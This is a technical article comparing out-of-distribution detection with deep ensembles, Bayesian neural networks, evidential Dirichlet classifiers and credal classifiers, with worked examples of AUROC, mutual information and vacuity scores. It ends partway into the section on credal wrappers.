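# Out-of-distribution detection with evidential and credal classifiers, compared with deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

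## The detection task and how ensembles and Bayesian networks score an input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. It matters because an ordinary image classifier with ten output classes assigns one of those ten labels to every image, even if the image shows an eleventh kind of object, a house number or pure noise. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that misdiagnoses a patient whose disease was absent from its training set.

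Several families of classifier are designed to flag out-of-distribution inputs. Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, the older families, compute several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. Evidential classifiers use a single network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and credal classifiers output a set of probability distributions instead of one. Supporters of the newer families argue that these outputs represent ignorance better. Testing that claim requires agreement on what a detector does and how to grade it.

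### The task and its metrics

A researcher uses a trained classifier to compute a score for each test input, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. The test set mixes in-distribution (ID) images, which come from the same source as the training data, with OOD images from other sources. A threshold on the score then divides the images into predicted ID and predicted OOD groups. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) formalizes this task with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and compares the predicted groups with the true ones.

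The standard metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. For example, if three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, there are nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image at 0.9 scores higher than all three ID images, and the ones at 0.3 and 0.5 each score higher than two. The OOD image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

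AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six numbers or multiplying them by a hundred leaves it at 0.78. This makes it convenient for comparing families of classifier, whose scores are on quite different scales. However, AUROC does not help an operator choose a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 catches all three OOD images but causes one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.7 causes no false alarms but misses two OOD images.

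The usual companion metric, FPR@95, does fix a threshold. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of detectors built on models that match images with text, defines it with ID as the positive class. Under this definition, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. If 300 of 1,000 OOD images pass a threshold that admits 950 of 1,000 ID images, FPR@95 is 30%, and lower is better. If OOD is the positive class instead, a natural choice for someone building an alarm, the 95% refers to OOD inputs detected and the false positives are ID inputs that set off the alarm. The same scores can give different FPR@95 values under the two conventions, but AUROC is the same under both.

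The choice of OOD images matters as much as the metric. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides them into near-OOD images, which show unseen classes that resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images, which differ plainly in content or domain. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) lists the datasets OpenOOD uses for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and photographs of places.

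The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is not sharp, and papers draw it in different places. In *probly*, which presents a software library and a benchmark of uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) treat the wildlife photographs in iNaturalist as far-OOD for models trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* lists them as near-OOD for the same training set. A "near-OOD average" in one paper may therefore not be comparable with one in another.

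Some test sets also include in-distribution images by mistake. Hofman and colleagues explain that the makers of NINCO, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, inspected each of its 5,879 images by hand because earlier sets included objects from the ImageNet classes. Giving such an image a low score is correct, but it lowers the detector's measured performance.

Two other kinds of input fall outside the near/far scheme. One is a familiar class under changed conditions, such as a drawing of a dog given to a network trained on photographs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) calls this covariate shift and, in its wider version of the task, counts such images as ID, so a good detector should accept them. The other is the adversarial input, an image deliberately altered to make the network misclassify it, by a change so small that a human may not see it.

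### Softmax, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

The cheapest score needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Shannon entropy then condenses the probabilities into a single number:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

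With three classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1.58 bits, when each has probability one third. An output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.57 bits. A detector could use entropy alone and flag every input above some threshold.

Softmax can give confident predictions far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with an idealised two-class problem. They fit a function within the range of the training data and extend it beyond that range, where a point far from every training example is assigned to class 1 with probability 1. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a moderate gap between them can produce near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. Training directly controls the gap only where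 there are labelled examples.

Entropy also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which the literature tries to separate. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the true label probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, if half of all readers would call a pen stroke a 1 and half would call it a 7, the correct output is 0.5 for each, and a network that gives this output has nothing left to learn about that stroke. A network could also produce the same softmax vector, and therefore the same entropy, for a letter of the alphabet because it was never trained on letters.

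Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, hold that a single softmax output captures only aleatoric uncertainty, because it treats the relation between input and label as precisely known. Representing epistemic uncertainty requires a second layer that describes the model's uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

### Why OOD detection became the stand-in test

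Researchers can check estimates of aleatoric uncertainty directly against repeated human labels, though these are expensive to collect. For CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers supplied 511,400 labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and the spread of votes on each image approximates its true label probabilities. No similar reference exists for epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the particular network and training run, and annotators can't report what a network hasn't learned.

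Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They noted that true values for uncertainty are usually not available, so they measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match long-run frequencies, and tested the networks on data unlike their training data. They trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in images of the same size. No digit label is correct for a letter, so a useful uncertainty estimate should be higher on the letters. They ran the same test on networks trained on house numbers, using the objects of CIFAR-10, and on networks trained on the dogs in ImageNet, using the rest of ImageNet.

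Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. They reason that an input from a distribution the model was not trained on is the prototypical case of ignorance. The main alternative is selective prediction, in which the classifier abstains on its most uncertain inputs and the researcher measures accuracy on the rest. That test separates methods poorly when accuracy is already high. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps between scores in selective prediction and clearer gaps in OOD detection.

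A flaw in the proxy appeared in the first experiments. Among the NotMNIST letters, the members of the ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. Every low score on an "I" counts as an error in this test, yet it is hard to say what the networks should have done differently. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) show a similar overlap for a digit classifier that receives pictures of clothing, where some digits always score high and some garments always score low. An AUROC below 1 therefore does not by itself show that a method estimates its epistemic uncertainty badly. Comparisons between methods on the same images are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

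### Four ways to get several predictions from one input

For each input, deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks both produce a collection of softmax vectors $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and treat its spread as epistemic uncertainty. They differ in how they generate the collection.

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks with the same architecture, trained separately with an ordinary loss. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. At test time, the ensemble averages the probabilities that the $M$ networks give for the input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended $M = 5$. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which is standard for other kinds of ensemble, and got worse results. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks benefit from more data. The diversity therefore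 comes from the starting weights and the order of the data. The hope is that training makes the networks agree wherever there are labelled examples, and that nothing makes them agree elsewhere.

The drawback of ensembles is training time. Hofman and colleagues report that ensemble-based methods with ten members took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with three hours for a single network. They started from pretrained weights to keep the training time manageable, so the ImageNet members shared a starting point and differed only through the randomness of further training. This is a weaker source of diversity than the original recipe.

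A Bayesian neural network (BNN) puts a probability distribution over its weights. Bayes' rule defines the ideal one, the posterior: a prior distribution over weights, reweighted by how well each setting of the weights explains the training data. For deep networks nobody can compute this exactly. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, approximate it with a variational method, which means choosing a simple family of distributions $q$ and searching for the member closest to the posterior. In their main version each weight gets its own Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training minimises

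$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(w)\,\|\,P(w)\,\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log P(D \mid w)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term keeps the distribution over the weights close to the prior $P(w)$, and the second rewards a good fit to the data $D$. Each training step draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, sets every weight to $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, computes the loss, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary backpropagation.

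To make predictions, the BNN repeatedly draws its weights using fresh noise, and each draw gives one softmax vector. The model has only twice as many parameters as a plain network, however many draws are made. Hofman and colleagues use 100 draws per input, and Wang and colleagues use ten. The prior must also be chosen, and Hofman and colleagues give it a standard deviation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. A poor result for a BNN may be partly due to such settings.

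MC dropout requires even less computation. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and practitioners normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They pass the same input through the network $T$ times, each time with a different random set of units missing, and collect $T$ predictions. Any network trained with dropout can do this without retraining. They argue mathematically that dropout training approximately fits the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions, which is why the method is called Bayesian.

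Lakshminarayanan and colleagues disagreed with that reading, arguing that a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and the dropout rate often does not. They preferred to see MC dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. The rate also affects performance. On MNIST they used 0.1 and found that 0.5 did worse, while Hofman and colleagues use 0.5 throughout, with 100 passes. The networks and datasets differ, so both choices may be reasonable, but a weak MC dropout score is hard to interpret without knowing the rate.

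The Laplace approximation works on a network that has already finished training. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, break it into three steps:

1. Train normally. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, ordinary training already searches for a peak of the posterior.
2. Measure the curvature of the loss at that peak, using the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). The inverse of this matrix becomes the covariance of a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get little spread, and flat directions get a lot.
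3. Draw weights from the Gaussian and run the input through the network once per draw.

The Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, which is too many to be practical for a modern network. The library that accompanies the paper therefore treats only the last layer as uncertain by default and leaves the rest fixed. Drawing weights in step 3 can also perform poorly with the usual approximations to the Hessian, so many users replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. This gives a Gaussian over the logits, and drawing logits from it and applying softmax again produces several predictions. *laplax* (2025), which describes another such library, adds that with a suitable weight penalty the linear version guarantees a valid covariance at any setting of the weights, which is useful because training rarely stops exactly at a peak.

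All the Laplace draws come from the neighbourhood of one solution, whereas ensemble members can reach quite different solutions. Daxberger and colleagues call it a misconception that this must make the Laplace approximation inferior. They also note that some earlier work tunes the width of the prior using OOD data. A method tuned that way has an advantage in any detection test over methods that had no access to such data.

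### Mutual information

Whatever produced the $M$ softmax vectors, the next step is the same. Average them into $\bar p$, and compute

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

This is the (approximate) mutual information between the label and the choice of member. The first term, the entropy of the averaged prediction, represents total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the individual predictions, represents the aleatoric part. Their difference is the epistemic part. MI also equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it measures disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the sum of those divergences, which is $M$ times the MI, to find images on which their networks disagreed.

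Suppose an ensemble has ten members and there are three classes. Nine members output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and one outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The average is (0.815, 0.135, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.85 bits. Each member's output has an entropy of 0.57 bits, since all ten contain the same three numbers in some order. MI is the difference, 0.28 bits. About four fifths of it comes from the one member that disagrees, because its output is far from the average and the other nine are close to it. The table compares this case with three others.

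| Outputs of the ten members | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the members (bits) | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), one (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Five (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), five (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 1.24 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| All ten (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| All ten (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

An even split raises MI to 0.67 bits, as it should. In the third row, every member spreads its probability equally over all the classes, so entropy is at its maximum and MI is exactly zero. Zero is correct if the image is equally likely to belong to any of the three classes, because more training data would not help. It is badly wrong if the image is a house number and the classes are animals. The ten vectors do not distinguish these cases, and MI always treats the input as the first case. Because MI detects only disagreement,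 it also misses the members' shared ignorance in the last row, where all ten networks extrapolate confidently in the same direction. MI is again zero there, and entropy is low as well.

Milder shared uncertainty also lowers MI. If the nine-to-one split stays the same but the members are less confident, so that nine output (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and one outputs (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), MI falls from 0.28 to 0.06 bits. Ideally, each network becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but that drop in confidence can push the score down towards the ID range.

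The obvious fix is to use the entropy of the average prediction instead, which gives the third row a high score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did this with the NotMNIST letters, and the entropy of their ensemble rose with the number of members much faster than that of MC dropout. But this entropy can be as high for an ambiguous digit as for a letter, and MI is used to tell those two cases apart.

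The method that produces the predictions and the score that summarises them are separate choices. The same ten vectors can yield MI, the entropy of the average, or a credal set built from the lowest and highest probability that the members give each class. An evidential classifier has no members to compare, so it needs its own score. A claim such as "credal classifiers detect OOD inputs better than ensembles" is therefore too vague to test. We can instead test whether a given family, with a given score, reaches a higher AUROC than an ensemble or a BNN scored by MI, on near-OOD, far-OOD or adversarial inputs, when the underlying networks are otherwise comparable.

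## How evidential classifiers score an input

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks need several predictions for each test input. An evidential classifier is a single network whose output describes a spread of predictions, so one forward pass gives the class probabilities and an uncertainty score without sampling. This takes about as much computation as running an ordinary classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents this saving as the main attraction, because the computation that ensembles and Bayesian methods require deters many industrial users.

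### The Dirichlet output and vacuity

A softmax output is one vector of class probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution gives a density to every possible vector of $K$ class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, and $B(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Write $S$ for the sum of the parameters. The classifier uses the distribution's mean as its prediction, which is $\alpha_k / S$ for class $k$. If every parameter is 1, the density is uniform over all probability vectors. If $S$ grows while the mean stays the same, the density becomes more concentrated around the mean.

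Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, treat the parameters as counts of evidence. They replace the softmax layer with a function whose output is never negative, and take that output as the evidence $e_k$ for each class. The Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, so a network that finds no evidence outputs the flat distribution. Their uncertainty score, now usually called vacuity, is

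$$u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The formula comes from subjective logic, a calculus of belief that assigns each class a belief of $e_k / S$. These beliefs and $u$ add up to 1, where $u$ is the belief assigned to the whole set of classes, which amounts to "I don't know".

With three classes and evidence (10, 0, 0), the parameters are (11, 1, 1) and $S$ is 13. The leading class has a probability of 0.85, and vacuity is 3/13, or 0.23. With no evidence, $S$ is 3 and vacuity is 1. With evidence (10, 10, 0), $S$ is 23 and vacuity is 0.13. This is lower than in the first case, even though the evidence is split equally between two classes, because vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence. Gao and colleagues use a separate term, dissonance, for uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence.

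A Dirichlet output can separate an ambiguous image from a completely foreign one, even though mutual information (MI) can score the two alike. Evidence (100, 100, 100) and evidence (0, 0, 0) both give a mean probability of one third per class, but vacuity is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Whether a real network produces large evidence for ambiguous inputs and none for foreign ones depends on how it learns.

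### The 2018 loss and its penalty weight

Ordinary training does not teach a network how much evidence to output. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by the same number leaves the mean unchanged. A loss that depends only on the mean, such as cross-entropy, therefore does not constrain $S$. The loss of an ordinary softmax classifier leaves $S$ unconstrained in this way. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, show that such a classifier fits the evidential framework if $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the exponential of the logit, without the added 1. $K/S$ can then exceed 1, and they no longer interpret it as vacuity.

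Sensoy and colleagues therefore use a loss that includes $S$. They take the squared distance between the label and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet, and average it over all such draws. With $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat p_k$ for the mean, the result is

$$\sum_{k} (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_{k} \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}$$

The first sum is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The paper also reports testing two logarithmic losses, which were less stable and tended to produce excessive belief.

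Suppose the correct answer is class 1. The loss is 0.83 with no evidence and 0.05 with evidence (10, 0, 0), so training encourages the network to produce evidence for the right class. With evidence (10, 10, 0) the loss is 0.53, so evidence split equally between the right class and a wrong one is still penalised less than no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. A large circle is good evidence for a zero, but some sixes contain one too. If there are few such sixes, weakening the response to circles raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network continues to produce evidence for zero on those sixes.

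The training loss includes a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for evidence assigned to incorrect classes. Setting the correct class's Dirichlet parameter to 1 removes the evidence for that class, and the penalty is the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the flat Dirichlet. If the first of three classes is correct, evidence (10, 0, 0) leaves parameters (1, 1, 1) and the penalty is zero. Evidence (10, 10, 0) leaves (1, 11, 1) and the penalty is 2.45 before weighting.

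The penalty weight $\lambda$ determines which output has the lower loss when the network cannot tell two classes apart. At $\lambda = 1$, the total loss for evidence (10, 10, 0) is 2.97, and outputting no evidence gives a much lower loss. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the total is 0.55, and keeping the conflicting evidence is better. For an input whose training labels split evenly between two of the three classes, the output with the lowest average loss has a vacuity of about 0.86 at $\lambda = 1$ and below 0.1 at $\lambda = 0.01$, even though the input and the amount of data are the same. With a heavy penalty, vacuity therefore reflects aleatoric uncertainty, although it is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

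Sensoy and colleagues raise the penalty's weight gradually to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty at the start could push misclassified examples to the flat distribution before the network has learned anything about them. In their benchmark, Hofman and colleagues chose a final weight of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. A weak result for an evidential classifier may partly reflect the choice of weight, just as a weak result for MC dropout may partly reflect the dropout rate.

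Neither part of the loss uses inputs from outside the training distribution. The method assumes that an unfamiliar image will lack the patterns the network has learned to count as evidence. This is plausible for some images, but nothing enforces it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the basic Dirichlet model has no mechanism for recognising inputs far from the training data. Two other designs are meant to provide one.

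### Prior networks and posterior networks

Malinin and Gales train on OOD examples. Their prior network also outputs Dirichlet parameters, but each training image has a target distribution. For an ID image, the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the correct class, and the researcher chooses the sum of its parameters in advance. For an OOD image, the target is the flat Dirichlet. Training minimises the KL divergence between target and output on both kinds of image. These targets are meant to make the network output a flat distribution for an OOD image and a sharp one in the middle of the probability simplex for an ambiguous ID image, which amounts to a confident prediction of even odds.

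Malinin and Gales suggest obtaining OOD training images either by generating points at the edge of the training distribution or by using a different real dataset. Both options assume that later OOD inputs will resemble those used in training. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) reject this assumption because no finite dataset can represent everything outside the training distribution. On inputs unlike either training set, the predicted Dirichlet parameters can take any value. When they trained a prior network on MNIST digits with random noise as the OOD data, it became more confident far from the digits.

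This training gives prior networks an advantage in comparisons, as tuning on OOD data does for Laplace approximations. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of Dirichlet methods, lists several variants that don't need OOD data. One of them trains a single Dirichlet network to imitate an ensemble, so the ensemble is needed during training but not at test time.

The posterior network of Charpentier and colleagues needs no OOD data. An encoder network first compresses the image into a short feature vector $z$. For each class $c$, a normalizing flow, which is a flexible model of a probability density, then estimates how densely the training examples of that class populate the region around $z$. The Dirichlet parameter is

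$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c \, P(z \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. The density integrates to 1 over the feature space, so the evidence for a class integrates to $N_c$. Charpentier and colleagues describe this as a certainty budget. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, for instance, so the network has 5,000 units of evidence for "cat" to distribute over the whole feature space. Assigning a lot of it near the training cats leaves little for anywhere else. In the networks described so far, by contrast, a plain output layer sets the evidence and nothing limits its total.

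The budget applies to features, but the detector's inputs are images, so the method assumes that the encoder maps unfamiliar images to low-density regions of feature space. Charpentier and colleagues derive the score's behaviour with the encoder held fixed, for feature vectors whose density goes to zero. An encoder that has learned to separate ten classes could still map an image of a house number to the region occupied by truck images, and it would then receive as much evidence as a truck image does.

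Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that the posterior-network loss matches that of a later version of the prior network with the OOD term removed. The two designs still differ in whether they use OOD data and in whether the evidence comes directly from the output layer or from a density model.

### The scores in use

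Any of these networks can report vacuity, and there are two common alternatives. One is the MI of the Dirichlet. The formula is the one for ensembles, with the finite list of members replaced by all the probability vectors that the Dirichlet could produce. No sampling is necessary, because the average entropy has an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\hat p) - \left[ \psi(S+1) - \sum_{k} \hat p_k \, \psi(\alpha_k + 1) \right]$$

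Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and entropies are in natural units (dividing by 0.693 gives bits). The other alternative is differential entropy, which measures how widely the density itself spreads:

$$h = -\int \mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \, \ln \mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \, dp$$

The differential entropy of the Dirichlet is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. It can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The table gives all three scores for four outputs.

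| Evidence | Mean prediction | Vacuity | MI (bits) | Differential entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| (10, 0, 0) | (0.85, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.23 | 0.09 | −4.53 |
| (10, 10, 0) | (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) | 0.13 | 0.06 | −4.36 |
| (100, 100, 100) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.01 | 0.005 | −6.53 |

All three scores rank the empty output highest and the well-supported tie lowest, but they order the middle two differently. Vacuity and MI rank the conflicting evidence as more familiar than (10, 0, 0), while differential entropy ranks it as slightly less familiar. The same network can therefore get a different AUROC from each score.

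Within one classifier $K$ is constant, so ranking inputs by vacuity is the same as ranking them by total evidence from least to most. This no longer holds when the number of classes varies, as it can when a language model answers multiple-choice questions. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, shows that scoring ID questions with four options and OOD questions with five, at the same $S$, multiplies every OOD score by 1.25, which improves the apparent separation without any change to the model.

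The Dirichlet also limits the information available to any score. When all its parameters are at least 1, it has at most one peak. For evidence (10, 10, 0), that peak lies midway between the first two classes. If five members of an ensemble assign nearly all probability to one class and five to another, their predictions form two separate clusters, which no such Dirichlet can reproduce. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a more general distribution that can have several peaks.

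### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Several recent variants keep the Dirichlet and change how the network arrives at its evidence. Each targets a particular fault.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, address training examples that an evidential network can't learn from. A network learns from an example through the gradient of the loss, which in an evidential network passes through the function that turns logits into evidence. The 2018 version used ReLU, which turns every negative logit into zero evidence and makes the gradient exactly zero. Smoother functions help only a little. At a logit of −5, both the exponential and softplus (a smoothed ReLU) let through less than 1% of the gradient. Once an example has zero evidence for all classes, the network learns nothing from it, even though its label is available. Pandey and colleagues demonstrated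 this with a network trained on four digits. It learned two of them and then stalled because the other two had reached zero evidence. The KL penalty can't fix this because it only pushes evidence down.

Their repair, a generalized evidence regularization, adds a term to the loss whenever the logit $o$ of the correct class is negative:

$$-u \cdot o$$

The gradient of this term with respect to that logit is $-u$, so the term pushes the logit up most strongly when vacuity is 1 and more weakly as evidence builds up. The paper also proposes a new output-layer function, exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, which keeps a useful gradient at low evidence without letting evidence grow exponentially as logits increase. Raising evidence is in some tension with out-of-distribution detection, because a detector should give zero evidence for a foreign image. However, the regularization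 acts only on labelled training examples, where zero evidence is a failure.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem, in which the network produces too much evidence. The 2018 penalty exempts the correct class, and the rest of the loss keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, so training keeps increasing it. It can do this most easily by making the features and weights larger. An unfamiliar image that happens to activate the features strongly, for example because of an unusual stain on a microscope slide, then receives a lot of evidence too.

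They make two changes. The first applies the KL penalty to all classes, the correct one included. They derive the new loss from variational inference, the approach that Blundell and colleagues used for weights, here applied to the class probabilities. The second change replaces the last layer. Each class gets a learned prototype vector, and the evidence depends on the cosine of the angle between the image's features and that prototype:

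$$e_k = \mathrm{softplus}\big(\gamma\,(\cos_k - m)\big)$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the threshold $m$. Doubling the features does not change the angle, so feature magnitude no longer adds evidence, and evidence has a ceiling because the cosine can't exceed 1. With $\gamma = 20$ and $m = 0.5$, a perfect match gives 10 units of evidence and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.0025. OOD detection now relies on the assumption that the features of unseen inputs point away from every prototype. Hayta and colleagues report that the developers of a variant called Re-EDL instead recommend dropping the penalty altogether for better OOD detection.

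Extending the penalty to all classes bounds the evidence, but the bound then depends partly on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) treat this dependence as the central fault in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. For a loss with a logarithmic error term and a penalty on all classes, they show that a sufficiently flexible network gives each training example $1/\lambda$ units of evidence, all for the labelled class. With ten classes, vacuity on the training data is 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 0.09 if $\lambda$ is 0.01, regardless of the number of examples.

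They replace the constant with an estimate of how much training data lies near the input $x$:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n \cdot d(x) \cdot P(k \mid x)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the training set, $d(x)$ is the estimated density of the training data at $x$, and $P(k \mid x)$ is the output of an ordinary classifier. The 1 is the flat prior, and other priors are possible. The posterior network also turns density into counts, but it fits one density per class, jointly with its encoder. Carlotti and colleagues fit a single overall density separately from the classifier, so the classifier can be of any kind, even a random forest. They model the density of the pixels on MNIST and of 640 classifier features on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version therefore again assumes that unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features.

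In this formula, the class probabilities add up to 1, so $S$ equals $K + n \cdot d(x)$, and the order of the inputs by vacuity depends only on $d(x)$. The classifier affects that order only if it supplies the features for the density model. If this method outperforms an ensemble at OOD detection, the improvement is mostly due to the density model, which one could also attach to an ordinary softmax classifier.

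## How credal and random-set classifiers score an input

The Dirichlet output of an evidential classifier assigns a density to every possible vector of class probabilities. A credal classifier instead outputs a credal set for each input. This is a convex set of probability vectors, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and the classifier treats all of them as possible without ranking them. A set with one member represents precise knowledge of the class probabilities, and a set containing every possible vector represents complete ignorance. The out-of-distribution (OOD) detection score is usually some measure of the set's size.

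### The argument from ignorance

Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and someone who knows nothing about the coin usually gives the same answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses this example to question whether a probability distribution can represent a lack of knowledge. A set of probabilities can distinguish the two cases, with the single value 0.5 for the coin known to be fair and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

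A Bayesian can already distinguish the two coins by putting a probability distribution over the chance of heads. This distribution is concentrated entirely at 0.5 for the fair coin and is uniform between 0 and 1 for the unknown coin. The coin example is therefore an argument against a single softmax vector, but not against Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) or Dirichlet outputs.

Proponents of sets also argue that a uniform density can add information that nobody had. Suppose we know only that a quantity lies between 1 and 2. A uniform density gives values above 1.5 a probability of one half. The reciprocal of the quantity lies between 0.5 and 1, and a uniform density over the reciprocal gives the same event a probability of one third. We know no more about the reciprocal than about the quantity, so at least one of these densities must add information. An interval avoids this problem, because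 the interval from 1 to 2 becomes the interval from 0.5 to 1 without any further assumption. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) makes the same point about classifiers, where a uniform distribution over models does not normally produce a uniform distribution over their predictions. A prior over weights that looks neutral can therefore favour some predictions before training starts.

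Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, add that using a distribution always requires stronger assumptions than dividing models into plausible and implausible ones, though they concede that a set appears to carry less information. These arguments concern what a set can represent, but a detector also needs sets that grow on unfamiliar inputs. Whether they do depends on how the classifier constructs them.

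### Credal sets from existing ensembles and BNNs

The simplest construction needs no new training. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, start from the softmax vectors that a deep ensemble or a BNN already produces. For each class $k$, the credal wrapper records the lowest probability $\underline{p}_k$ and the highest probability $\overline{p}_k$ among those vectors. The credal set contains every probability vector that stays within all the intervals:

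$$\mathcal{C} = \Big\{\, p \;:\; \underline{p}_k \le p_k \le \overline{p}_k \ \text{for all } k, \ \ \sum_k p_k = 1 \Big\}$$

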